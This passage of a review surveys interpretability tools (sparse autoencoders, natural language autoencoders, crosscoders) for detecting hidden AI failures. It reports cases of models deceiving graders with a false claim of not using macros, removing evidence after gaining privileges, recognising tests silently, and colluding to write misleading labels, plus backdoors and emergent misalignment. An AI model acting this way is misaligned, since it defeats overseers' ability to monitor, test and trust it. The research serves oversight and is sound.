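A label can score well and still be too broad. Suppose a feature responds only to French legal writing but its label is "legal writing". The 50 texts that do not activate the feature are chosen at random and may include one English legal text or none, so the label will probably score at least 0.99. Averages over many features can also mislead. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, pointed out in 2025 that an SAE could have an excellent average score if it had thousands of clear features that are hardly ever active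 and a few unintelligible ones that account for most of the activity. They recommend giving more weight to features that are active more often.

These labels also describe only what turns a feature on and leave out its effect on the model's answers, which matters more for safety. *From Input to Output* (2026) presents an agent that labels features using evidence of both and reuses successful revisions when it labels later features. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) generates a label from the feature's direction in the decoder.

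Other agents test their own labels. The agent in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) writes 12 texts that should activate a feature if the label is right and 12 similar ones that should not. It runs them through the model, looks at where the label failed, and revises the label up to four times. One feature's first label was about expressions of knowledge in technology and troubleshooting, but after the tests the agent concluded that the feature responded to informal French in such texts.

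Their overall results are weaker evidence than the French example that testing can correct a label. One of the four revised labels ranked above the original for 83% of features with Claude 4 Sonnet as the labelling model, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 64% with GPT-4o mini. But if all five labels were equally good, one of the revisions would rank above the original 80% of the time by chance.

The same system can also look for features, but someone has to supply groups of texts to compare, such as harmful and harmless requests. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando leave fully unsupervised discovery to future work.

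### Known and unknown concepts

By 2025, many researchers doubted that SAEs were useful. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested them on 113 classification tasks, such as deciding whether a name belonged to a basketball player or whether a headline had appeared on a front page. They trained some classifiers on a model's raw activations and others on the strengths of its SAE features. For each task, they picked the classifier that did best on practice examples and measured it on new ones. They picked an SAE classifier in only 14 of the 113 tasks, and including SAE classifiers among the options slightly lowered average performance. SAEs also did not help on average when examples were few, unbalanced or wrongly labelled.

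The team had hoped for a different answer. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* describes how they repeatedly found promising results for SAEs that disappeared once they worked hard on a simple alternative.

Smith and colleagues compared SAEs with a linear probe, a single direction in the activations fitted to labelled examples, at detecting harmful intent in users' requests. Some requests were disguised with tricks that had not appeared in training. On these new tricks, the probe rated a harmful request above a harmless one about 99.9% of the time. Single SAE features did much worse, and a combination of about 20 worked well on familiar kinds of request but less well on new ones. Partly because of these results, Google DeepMind's team lowered the priority of basic research on SAEs. It kept them as a tool and thought they might still help investigate unexplained failures.

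Peng, Movva and colleagues argue that these experiments tested SAEs on the wrong task, because the researchers already knew which concept they wanted. They could, for instance, collect examples of harmful intent and fit a probe directly to the activations, which contain at least as much information as the SAE's imperfect reconstruction. Similarly, anyone who wants to steer a model towards talking about the Golden Gate Bridge can ask it to, and in a test with 500 concepts that Peng and colleagues cite, asking worked better than turning up an SAE feature. Researchers cannot fit a probe to a concept that nobody has thought of, but an SAE gives them a list of candidates, which they can search for those that meet some criterion.

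Their main example is a search for what makes people click on news headlines. Researchers trained an SAE on numerical representations of the headlines, picked out the features that best predicted clicks, and had a language model label them. This produced more statistically significant hypotheses than methods without an SAE, and human raters found the hypotheses more helpful. A similar search through the human judgements used to train chat models found that people often preferred toxic answers. Mistakes matter less in this kind of work because researchers can check a hypothesis against the texts themselves, without relying on the feature that suggested it.

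SAE-like methods have also revealed unexpected steps in a model's computation. A model wrote "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", then a second line ending in "rabbit". A feature for "rabbit" was already active before the second line began, which suggested that the model had planned the rhyme. Researchers confirmed this by intervening on the features.

The distinction explains why the same tool can fail at detection and still be useful for exploration. When Smith and colleagues examined their training data, a feature for question marks stood out. They realised that only the harmless requests contained questions, so a classifier could have scored well by looking for question marks. They doubt they would have noticed this with probes alone. However, Kantamneni and colleagues made similar discoveries with a simpler method that didn't need an SAE. They looked at which texts from a large general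 collection most strongly activated an ordinary probe.

Peng and colleagues also use "unknown" in a weaker sense than people who worry about unforeseen failures. They mean that researchers don't know which concept answers their question, though the concept itself may be familiar. Someone studying headlines understands surprise but may not know that it attracts clicks. Researchers also need a question to start with, such as what predicts clicks. SAEs are therefore best suited to finding an unexpected cause of a failure that researchers can already measure. If nobody has noticed or measured the failure, researchers have nothing to rank the features by and must go through the whole list.

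### The hope of a complete list

Some researchers originally hoped to go through the whole list of features. *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023), an essay on the aims of Anthropic's interpretability research, explains that safety researchers would like to be able to say that a model will never lie or manipulate people. Tests cannot establish this, because there are too many possible inputs. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10<sup>50</sup> possible ten-token prompts. But the same features recur across all of them, so a complete list of features might give researchers a manageable way to cover everything the model does.

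A model needs to represent deception to summarise *Othello* or recognise a scam, so even with a complete list of features, it would be wrong to aim for the simple claim that "no feature of this model represents deception". Researchers would have to show instead that the model's features for deception play no part in choosing what it tells its users, which requires knowing how features affect one another as well as what they are. Olah, who had developed the idea with colleagues in 2022, called it vague and "highly speculative".

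Current lists are incomplete because the reconstruction always leaves out part of the activation, and that part has no features or labels. In the experiments by Korznikov and colleagues, one of the better SAEs accounted for 85% of the variation in the activations. The missing 15% may be mostly noise, but Smith and colleagues found that the part an SAE leaves out can contain information relevant to safety. They trained one probe for harmful intent on the original activations and another on the SAE's reconstructions. The two probes did almost equally well on familiar kinds of request, but the one trained on reconstructions did noticeably worse on new kinds, so the reconstructions had lost information that helped to recognise unfamiliar attacks.

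An SAE can also miss most of a model's features while reconstructing its activations fairly well. Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so Korznikov and colleagues made artificial activations out of 3,200 features they chose. Some features were active in about one example in 16 and others in only one in 300,000. Four types of SAE each accounted for about 71% of the variation in these activations, but three found only 7 to 9% of the features and the fourth found 43%. Almost all the features the SAEs found were among the most common.

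This bias towards common features is a serious problem in a search for unforeseen failures. A feature that is active only when the input contains a secret phrase, or only when the model has a chance to escape supervision, would be extremely rare in ordinary text, so learning it would barely reduce an SAE's loss. The exact percentages may not carry over to language models, because the artificial features were active independently of one another, unlike real ones. But the bias has the same cause in language models, a loss that depends mostly on how well the SAE reconstructs common activations.

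Clear labels do not show that a list of features is right, either. Korznikov and colleagues trained some SAEs on real activations while forcing every feature to stay close to a randomly chosen direction. The labels of these features scored 0.88 on average, compared with 0.90 for a normal SAE of the same type. Among tens of thousands of directions, many will match some recognisable group of texts whether or not the model uses them as units. The team regards this as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs and does not conclude that SAEs are useless. Anthropic's researchers had already acknowledged in the Transformer Circuits Thread that they had no clear evidence of having found the "true features" or all of them.

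A complete and accurate list of features could still hide a dangerous behaviour, because features that are harmless separately may be harmful together. For example, a model needs a feature for security holes to repair them and a feature for inexperienced users to teach them, so neither would look suspicious on a list. Yet giving an inexperienced user insecure code without a warning involves both. Checking every combination quickly becomes impractical, since an SAE with 16,384 features has about 134 million pairs and more than 700 billion groups of three. Most combinations will never matter, and Olah hopes that features will form families that people can examine together, such as one for the same word in different languages, but it isn't clear that harmful combinations would fall within such families.

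### How labels go wrong

The list is also only as useful as its labels, since hardly anyone will look at the features themselves. In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied how labelling fails for 16,384 features from one layer of Gemma-2-9B. Three language models each labelled every feature, and each label received three automatic scores. Three interpretability researchers then used the team's software to sort the features into five categories. Each researcher examined a small number by hand, and a classifier extended their judgements to the rest.

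The researchers classed between 45 and 51% of the features as well explained. They put another 43 to 46% in a category called "noisy activation", meaning the texts that activated the feature had no coherent pattern. These failures come from the SAE, so a better labelling model would not help. Most of the remaining features had a real pattern that the labels missed, either in the wording, such as a shared prefix, or in the subject or tone.

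The rarest problem, and the hardest to see, was a gap in what a feature responded to. One feature responded to words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not to "state", which had its own feature. Each feature seemed sensible separately, and the gap became obvious only when a researcher compared them. If a feature for deception had a similar gap, a monitor that relied on it would miss some kinds of deception, and the feature's label would not show the gap.

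Automatic scores were poor at catching noisy features. Kim and colleagues compared the three researchers' judgements with a procedure that relied on automatic scores and fixed thresholds. The procedure correctly identified only 10% of the noisy features and classed 58% as well explained, while the researchers correctly identified 67 to 87%. However, the researchers were worse at recognising good labels, and each one's overall result was only slightly better than the procedure's. Combining their judgements gave a much better result.

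These figures are uncertain because there are no known correct answers to check them against. Kim and colleagues checked the results against 233 features that one of them had labelled with suggestions from Claude Opus 4.8, and this sample contained many difficult cases. The classifier used to extend the researchers' judgements was also much less accurate than the judgements themselves, so the estimate that about half the features are well explained is rough. But even if the true share were 90%, more than 1,600 features in this one layer would have unreliable labels.

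Kim and colleagues treat agreement between the three labelling models as a sign that a label is reliable, but they recognise that the models may share biases. One of the researchers read the models' shared answers before looking at the texts, and later changed three judgements under the influence of those answers. Models might also mislead people deliberately, and Kim and colleagues cite an experiment in which language models coordinated to write misleading labels for features. Olah raised a similar worry in 2023, when he questioned whether people should trust an AI model to help check the safety of other models.

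## Translating internal activity into sentences

A sparse autoencoder can describe an activation only in terms of the features on its list. In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, which describes a method for translating an activation directly into a few sentences of English without such a list. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two models. The verbaliser turns an activation into text, and the reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. If the rebuilt activation is close to the original, the text must have carried much of the original's information.

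### How the two models learn

Researchers start with three copies of the model they want to study. They leave the first, the target, unchanged and collect activations from it, usually at a layer about two-thirds of the way through. The second copy, the verbaliser, receives a prompt that asks for an explanation and contains a placeholder token, whose usual numbers the researchers replace with the activation. It then writes four or five short passages totalling fewer than 500 tokens. The third copy, the reconstructor, is cut off at the layer the activation came from. It reads the explanation, and a final learned step converts its own activation at the last token into a guess at the original activation.

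Without preparation, the verbaliser writes nonsense because it has never encountered an activation in place of a word. The team therefore gives both models a warm start. It cuts off ordinary texts at random points and asks Claude Opus 4.5 which four or five features a language model would most need to predict what comes next. One text about Korean history stopped at "Annals of the Jos", and Claude wrote in its summary that the next token had to complete the name of the Joseon dynasty. The verbaliser learns to write these summaries from the activations at the cutoff points, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the summaries. The summaries are only Claude's guesses about what a model might be processing, and the team acknowledges that they introduce unknown biases.

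After the warm start, the two models learn without summaries, by reinforcement learning. The verbaliser writes several explanations of an activation **h**, and the reconstructor turns each explanation *z* into a guess, AR(*z*). The reward for an explanation is

*r* = −‖**h** − AR(*z*)‖²

If one explanation leads to a squared error of 0.2 and another to an error of 0.5, their rewards are −0.2 and −0.5, and training makes the verbaliser more likely to write explanations like the better one. Meanwhile, the reconstructor learns from its own errors. Both models are therefore reducing the same loss:

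*L* = average of ‖**h** − AR(*z*)‖²

A further penalty discourages the verbaliser from drifting too far from the way it wrote after the warm start.

The loss means little by itself, so the team reports the fraction of variance explained (FVE). It compares the loss with the error that would result from always guessing the average activation, **h̄**:

FVE = 1 − *L* / (average of ‖**h** − **h̄**‖²)

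An FVE of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than guessing the average, and an FVE of 1 means it is perfect. Suppose there are only two activations, (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6). Their average is (0.8, 0), and each is a squared distance of 0.36 from it. If the reconstructor returns (0.96, 0.28) for the first and (0.96, −0.28) for the second, each squared error is 0.16² + 0.32², or 0.128. The FVE is then 1 − 0.128/0.36, or about 0.64. The warm start alone typically gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and the fully trained NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8, so even the best explanations left about a fifth of the variation unaccounted for.

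The reward doesn't require the text to be true or even readable, so the two models could in principle develop a private code. In early experiments without the warm start, some verbalisers wrote garbled text while the FVE kept rising. To check the finished NLAs for a code, the team paraphrased the explanations, shuffled the points and translated them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so the reconstructor was relying mostly on the ordinary meaning of the words.

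The team also tested whether the explanations describe something that affects the model's behaviour. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the line about a man who saw a carrot and had to grab it, which earlier researchers had used to show that a model plans its rhymes. The explanation of the model's activation at the end of that line already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse and the carrots to cheese, then ran the original and edited explanations through the reconstructor. They added the difference between the two results to the model's activation. When they made this change large enough, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The method worked only about half the time, and some of the new lines made little sense, but the result is good evidence that the explanation reflected a real plan.

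### Reading without a question

Some other models that read activations, such as activation oracles (a term from an earlier paper by Karvonen and colleagues), need both an activation and a question, like "What language is this text in?" Researchers train oracles on activations for which they already know the answers, for instance because an instruction earlier in the conversation set the topic. Oracles suit researchers who already suspect something, but someone looking for an unknown unknown doesn't know what to ask. An NLA's explanations include whatever helps to rebuild the activation, so they can cover subjects that nobody asked about.

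Answers to questions are also weaker evidence than an NLA's explanations. If a researcher asks an oracle whether the model identified a user as a Russian speaker, the oracle may answer yes because the question makes that answer plausible. If "Russian" appears in an NLA's explanation, it cannot have come from the researcher's wording. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles and found that simple changes to a question's wording shifted scores by around 10%. The oracles also gave made-up answers confidently.

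*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) tests whether NLA explanations contain information that a model does not give when asked. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, judged the age of a blog's author, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's writer. For almost all of the 32 wordings of the request, Qwen did better when it read NLA explanations of a few of its own activations than when it read the text. Qwen had apparently encoded clues that it didn't use in its answers. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the text alone, so these tests leave little hidden information for an NLA to find in a stronger model.

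Explaining activity without first asking a question reduces the need for foresight, but someone still has to choose which conversations and tokens to examine and notice anything odd in the explanations. Other AI models can search and group thousands of explanations, but if they are instructed to look for deception, they may miss a different kind of problem. The warm start also trained the verbaliser on which kinds of things to mention.

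### Replies in Russian

The best example of an NLA leading researchers to something they didn't know comes from Anthropic's pre-release tests of Claude Opus 4.6. Early versions sometimes replied in Russian, Spanish, Arabic or another language to prompts written entirely in English. In one conversation that ended with a reply in Russian, the user's mention of vodka was probably not the cause, though it seemed an obvious one. The NLA's explanations referred to Russian at tokens before the word "vodka", and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed the drink to champagne.

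According to the explanations, the model was fixated on the idea that the user's first language was "really" Russian, not English. The team then examined five conversations that had each switched to a different language, and counted how often each language appeared in the explanations. In all five, the language of the eventual reply appeared in the explanations well before the model used it. Other foreign languages hardly ever appeared, so the references to Russian were not just a habit of the verbaliser.

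The researchers asked what training would make a model search for a user's secret native language. They suspected that someone preparing the fine-tuning examples had translated foreign prompts into English but mistakenly left the replies in the original language. A model can predict such replies only by working out the original language from faint clues in the English. They later found training data that matched this description.

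This is strong evidence for the method, because the explanations led to faulty data that people could inspect without an NLA. But people had already noticed the replies in Russian, so the NLA helped to find the cause of a known failure. A search of the training data for English prompts with foreign replies might have found the same mistake, though the explanations gave the team a reason to look for it. It is much less certain that anyone reading the explanations beforehand would have predicted the failure, because a guess about a user's native language would not look alarming among thousands of other guesses about users.

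The NLA also helped explain another known problem with Opus 4.6, which sometimes ignored the results of its tools. In one test, the researchers rigged a calculator to return 492 for a sum whose answer is 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict, although its instructions were to report results accurately. The explanations indicated that it had worked out the answer before using the tool, and a separate feature-based method supported this. References to deception appeared only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers therefore concluded that it had registered the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive anyone.

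### Recognising a test

Anthropic has also used NLAs to measure evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition, stated or not, that it is being tested. A model that behaves well because it recognises a test may behave differently in ordinary use, so its good results would mislead. According to *where we are on evaluation awareness*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models, examined early versions of Opus 4.6 and found so much evaluation awareness that it did not think it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

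Testers can count how often a model writes that it may be in a test, but a model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. In one of Anthropic's simulations, the model learns that an engineer named Kyle is going to replace it and that he is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. In one run, Opus 4.6 did not blackmail Kyle and wrote nothing about a test, but the NLA's explanations included the sentence "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

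Nobody can check such a sentence directly against what the model believed, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether their measure rose and fell when it should. They chose 50 random tokens from the model's replies in each conversation and had the NLA explain the activation at each. Another AI model then judged whether each explanation referred to a test. If at least one of the 50 did, they counted the model as aware of being tested in that conversation. Two of the researchers checked 186 of these judgements and agreed with 97% of them.

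The team applied the measure to 16 evaluations, seven of alignment and nine of capabilities, and to ordinary use for comparison. It flagged two of 50 conversations (4%) in which Anthropic's staff had used Claude for programming, and both were about designing evaluations. The team took 4% as an approximate noise floor, the rate to expect without real awareness. The rate exceeded 5% on 10 of the 16 evaluations, and on seven of those 10 the model never stated any awareness. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary of the research, gives rates of 16% for a test of destructive actions while coding and 26% for SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark. In ordinary conversations on Claude.ai, the rate was below 1%.

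The researchers also varied how strongly the model should suspect a test. They steered its activations towards or away from a direction associated with being in a test, and measured awareness rose or fell accordingly. They then had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to make them more realistic. For example, a chemistry exam question became a message from someone who had just made an unknown compound in a lab. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same in all eleven, although several of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

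These results make it likely that Opus 4.6 recognised some tests without saying so, but the percentages are rough. One flagged explanation out of 50 is enough to flag a conversation, so a judge that wrongly flagged one explanation in 1,000 would flag about 5% of conversations if its mistakes were independent. The noise floor is also uncertain, since two cases out of 50 are consistent with a true rate between about 0.5% and 14%. Rates such as 26% are clearly above the noise floor, but a rate just above 5% may not be.

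The measure can also miss awareness. In the blackmail test, it gave a lower rate than the model's own statements, apparently because the 50 tokens rarely fell in the short passage where the model mentioned a test. If a relevant thought occupies 20 tokens in a reply of 5,000, 50 random tokens have only about an 18% chance of including any part of it.

Another difficulty is that the verbaliser is itself a copy of Claude and can recognise famous benchmarks. It might receive an activation that encodes only a bug in a particular program and infer that the task came from SWE-bench. Making a prompt more realistic would also remove the clues for this inference, so the rewritten prompts cannot show whether it came from the verbaliser or the model being studied. The steering results are better evidence because the researchers did not change the prompts. A model that recognises the format of a well-known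 benchmark is also less worrying than one that behaves well because it suspects a trap.

Recent models appear to recognise tests more often. Anthropic now has an AI investigator examine transcripts with interpretability tools, and a judge then scores each one from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that internal evidence connects the model's awareness of being tested to a choice it made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of transcripts from Claude Mythos 5.2 reached that score, compared with 32 to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic barely estimates how this awareness changes the model's behaviour, and without an estimate readers cannot tell how far to discount the model's good results. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may also be more common than the company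 believes.

In 96% of runs in one of the UK AI Security Institute's own pre-release tests of Mythos 5.2, the model considered whether it was in an evaluation, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's findings. This does not contradict Anthropic's 43%, because a model can consider the question without acting on the answer. But if a model considers it in nearly every run, testers can hardly assume that it would behave the same way when it had no such doubt.

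### Unwritten thoughts about graders

A model that thinks about the grader during training may learn to satisfy the grader without doing the task properly. Anthropic found signs of this in Claude Mythos Preview before its release. One task forbade macros, shortcuts that stand for longer pieces of code. The model used one anyway and added a line at the top of its program saying it had not. The model wrote nothing about a grader, but the NLA's explanations described the line as a trick to mislead one.

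A careful reader of the program could have found the false statement without an NLA. The explanations added a motive, which is harder to verify. Bazzani and Mossing mention a similar case in which an early version of Mythos Preview devised a way to gain extra privileges on a computer and then removed the evidence. The explanations described the removal as an attempt to avoid detection. Bazzani and Mossing also report that researchers applied NLAs to Claude Opus 4.8 during its training. The explanations sometimes suggested that the model was thinking about a grader, although neither the prompt nor the model's reply mentioned one. In those cases, a reader would have had much less evidence from the text alone.

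Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether such explanations describe a real influence. They asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but included a line of code in its instructions that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The explanations of its internal activity did, and some raised the possibility of an alignment test. The researchers then edited the explanations so that even numbers earned a penalty, and steered the model with the difference between the two versions, as they had with the rabbit and the mouse. The model gave odd numbers more often, and random steering of the same kind had less effect. The behaviour changed with small details of the prompt, and the team could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

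Reading activations is becoming more valuable as models do more without writing anything down. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), of the UK AI Security Institute, conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let people oversee models are weakening, some faster than they had expected. In the tests that 凤凰网 describes, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote out no steps and still solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The earlier models that the institute had tested could do this only for problems that would take such a student about six minutes.

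### Invented details

The explanations often contain confabulations, which are false details produced by the interpreting model. For the couplet about the carrot, the NLA's explanation quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the text. For a text about Korean history, it named a historical source that the text never mentioned. People can catch these errors by rereading the text, but the NLA may also produce false descriptions of what the model it interprets is thinking, which they can't check against the text.

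Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract claims about the text from a set of explanations and check them. Claims about general themes were right more often than claims about names or quotations, and most false claims were at least related to the subject. True claims were also more likely to recur in the explanations of neighbouring tokens. The team therefore reads explanations for their themes, gives more weight to points that recur and tries to confirm important findings by another method. These rules are based on results for claims about the text, and applying them to claims about a model's reasoning assumes they work equally well there. Recurrence also would not guard against a consistent bias, since the same verbaliser writes every explanation.

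The confabulation rate stayed roughly flat with further training, even though deleting a true claim usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained new NLAs on three open models and found that the share of unsupported claims rose as reconstruction improved. They also examined four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. Between 76 and 93% of the claims in the explanations these produced were unsupported or contradicted by the text.

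The same explanations were still informative enough that another AI model, using only an explanation, could pick out the true continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96% of the time. Lek and colleagues count a claim as unsupported whenever it does not follow from the text, so an accurate report of an unwritten plan, such as the rabbit at the end of the first line, could count as a confabulation. Their figures show that readers should not trust the details, but they do not measure how often NLAs are wrong about a model's reasoning. Claims that go beyond the text matter most in a search for hidden failures, and they are also the hardest to check.

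Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that the reward is at fault, because a sentence can identify an activation without describing it correctly. If an explanation names a Korean king who does not appear in the text, the name may still improve the score by directing the reconstructor to activations about Korean history. The steering experiments answer part of this objection, since editing the meaning of an explanation sometimes changed the model's behaviour as expected, but they do not show that every claim in an explanation is accurate. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) therefore judges each claim separately and does not treat a good reconstruction as proof of the whole text.

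The reward can also ignore a true and useful statement. When all activations have length 1, Lek and colleagues show that the lowest average loss an explanation can achieve is

2 − 2‖**μ**‖

where **μ** is the average of all the activations that fit the explanation. Suppose that four activations are equally likely: (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). An explanation that rules out the last two has halved the possibilities. But the remaining two average to (0, 0), as all four did, so the loss is 2 with or without the explanation, and the verbaliser has no reason to include the information.

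Lek and colleagues propose giving the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the explanation, and rewarding explanations that help it remove the noise. In the example, a noisy copy may not show whether the original was (1, 0) or (0, 1), and the explanation would supply that information. On three models, this method kept much of the gain in useful information with a smaller increase in confabulation.

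Bazzani and Mossing tried a more direct remedy, using an AI judge in a short final phase of training to reward claims it could verify from the text and penalise false ones. This improved accuracy substantially and did little damage to most other abilities. When they applied the same reward throughout training, the explanations became vague and cautious. Because the judge can only check claims against the text, the method cannot directly teach a verbaliser to be accurate about unwritten reasoning.

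They also found that better reconstruction does not always make an NLA more useful. After the first 100 of 500 rounds of training, its explanations became less likely to reveal the historical period of a book or a plausible method behind a mathematical answer, even though reconstruction kept improving throughout. A developer who chose an NLA by its FVE alone might therefore pick one that is worse at finding problems.

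### Cost and missing information

An NLA writes about 500 tokens for every activation it explains. A transcript of 10,000 tokens would need five million tokens of explanation, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider longer transcripts impractical to cover in full. Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts when it searched for break-ins. Explaining just 50 tokens from each would have produced about 12 trillion tokens of explanation. Training also takes a lot of computation. The NLA for Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, took a day and a half to train on 16 powerful graphics processors. Developers therefore have to choose which transcripts to read, and they naturally choose those that already look suspicious.

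Bazzani and Mossing reduced the computation needed by averaging the activations of neighbouring tokens and explaining the average. This worked well when a model was making up a result, because signs of the invention were present throughout the passage, but badly for models trained to keep a secret word, because signs of the word appeared mainly at the start of the reply. Averaging over more tokens made the explanation less likely to contain the word. Averaging would probably also hide a brief thought about escaping supervision.

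The choice of layer also matters. For some of the secret words, explanations of activations from early layers revealed more than those from the later layer on which Bazzani and Mossing had trained the NLA. Giving the verbaliser activations from 28 layers at once helped with those words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that the layer mattered when they gave an NLA to AI agents looking for a hidden motive in another model.

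Even a complete and accurate account of what a model is thinking may not predict what it will do in a different situation. Bazzani and Mossing tested whether explanations could show that a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer, which depends on how the model would have answered without the hint. None of their improvements raised the score. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done otherwise. This would fit an earlier finding by Karvonen and colleagues that such tools did not help agents predict the effects of editing a prompt. An unforeseen failure usually appears in a situation that nobody has tried. If the activations in familiar situations contain no trace of the failure, an NLA can reveal it only after a person or another tool has produced the right situation.

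A model may also encode information that it cannot express in words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a model with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off. The model may be unable to describe the trigger, even when mathematical analysis of its activations can detect it. The verbaliser starts as a copy of the model and may inherit this inability. An idea with no human word would be even harder to express. The verbaliser would still write its usual four or five passages, and a reader would have no sign that anything was missing.

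## Comparing a model before and after training

Sparse autoencoders and natural language autoencoders usually examine one model at a time, and nearly everything they find is ordinary. A developer who has already tested one version of a model can limit the search to what changed in the next. Researchers call this model diffing, after the "diff" tools that show which lines of a program have changed. Anthropic compares auditing a new model from scratch to searching a million lines of code for security flaws, and diffing to reviewing only the 50 lines changed in an update.

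The list of changes should be short, because fine-tuning probably adjusts what a model learned in pretraining, its initial training on huge amounts of text, more than it adds anything new. Researchers can also compare the models without first guessing what went wrong. Anthropic suggests that comparing the sycophantic GPT-4o with its predecessor might have exposed the flattery before release, though Anthropic has not tried this.

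### One list of features for two models

If researchers train a separate SAE on each of two models, they get two lists of features and no way of matching them. A crosscoder is a kind of SAE that learns one list for both. It reads the two models' activations for the same text, computes a single strength for each feature, and rebuilds each model's activation using directions specific to that model. Feature *i* therefore has one direction in model A, **a**<sub>i</sub>, and another in model B, **b**<sub>i</sub>. Researchers compare their lengths:

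*R*<sub>i</sub> = ‖**a**<sub>i</sub>‖ / (‖**a**<sub>i</sub>‖ + ‖**b**<sub>i</sub>‖)

If both lengths are 0.5, *R* is 0.5 and the models share the feature equally. If the lengths are 0.9 and 0.1, *R* is 0.9 and the feature belongs mostly to A.

A standard crosscoder is biased towards shared features, because a feature that helps to rebuild both models' activations reduces its loss more. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) compared Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. Even the 500 features most specific to Llama had an average *R* of only 0.89, so their directions in Qwen were still about an eighth as long as in Llama. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore reserved some features for each model and barred them from helping to rebuild the other model's activations. In artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of them exclusive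 to one model, this version found more of the exclusive concepts than earlier designs did. It also usually raised more false alarms, which they consider acceptable in a safety audit in exchange for finding more exclusive concepts.

In Qwen, the new crosscoder found a feature for rhetoric that follows the Chinese Communist Party's line. When the researchers turned the feature down, the model became willing to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre. The feature appeared in all five runs of the method. Anthropic calls it the kind of unknown unknown that ordinary tests can miss, but the researchers had chosen this pair of models because of reports that another Chinese model refused to discuss such subjects. The result is therefore better evidence that the method can find a real difference without researchers specifying it in advance than that it can find one nobody suspected.

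Crosscoders are less convincing when they compare two versions of the same model. Researchers writing in the Transformer Circuits Thread found nearly equal numbers of "exclusive" features in a model before and after fine-tuning, and the ones they could interpret were similar in kind. If these features reflected what training had added, the two sets should have looked different. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) reports that existing crosscoders are not sensitive enough to recover the subtle changes that narrow fine-tuning makes.

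### The toxic persona

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) used an ordinary SAE to investigate why GPT-4o became broadly malicious after fine-tuning on insecure code or bad advice. They trained the SAE, which had 2.1 million features, on text from GPT-4o's pretraining. They then asked the model 44 open-ended questions before and after fine-tuning, and kept the 1,000 features whose average strength had risen most. They turned up each of these in the original GPT-4o and selected the ten that made it misbehave most without making it incoherent. Turning those ten down made the fine-tuned models misbehave less.

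In OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), the feature with the strongest effect responds to quotations from morally questionable characters, such as wartime airmen laughing about shooting at crowds. Wang and colleagues named it the "toxic persona" feature. Among the models they examined, the rise in this feature perfectly separated the misaligned models from the rest. Several of the other nine features respond to sarcasm, including satirical bad advice. The team suggests that a model learns to imitate many characters during pretraining, and that fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens the characters who would give them, which also makes the model more likely to say the other things those characters would say.

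If this is right, it would be a mistake to look only for features that one model has and the other lacks. The original GPT-4o already had the toxic persona feature, and fine-tuning made it more active. A crosscoder might well classify such a feature as shared, so an auditor using this approach would miss it.

Wang and colleagues already knew about emergent misalignment, and they took their 44 questions from the paper that reported it. To see how much this had helped, they repeated the ranking using only the fine-tuning data. The toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still in the top 100. Reading those 100 labels would have given someone good reason to ask whether insecure code had made the model malicious. This is the best evidence so far that a model's internals could have suggested the idea. However, the reader would still have had to recognise that those four features mattered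 more than the other 96. The team also does not know how to choose the features that cause misbehaviour without a known misbehaviour to measure.

It was also an easy case, because the fine-tuning was short and narrow and its effect was easy to notice. OpenAI later ranked features by their estimated influence on the model's output and found more of the features that cause misbehaviour. OpenAI expects ranking by activity alone to do even worse after broader fine-tuning.

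### Warning signs at low doses

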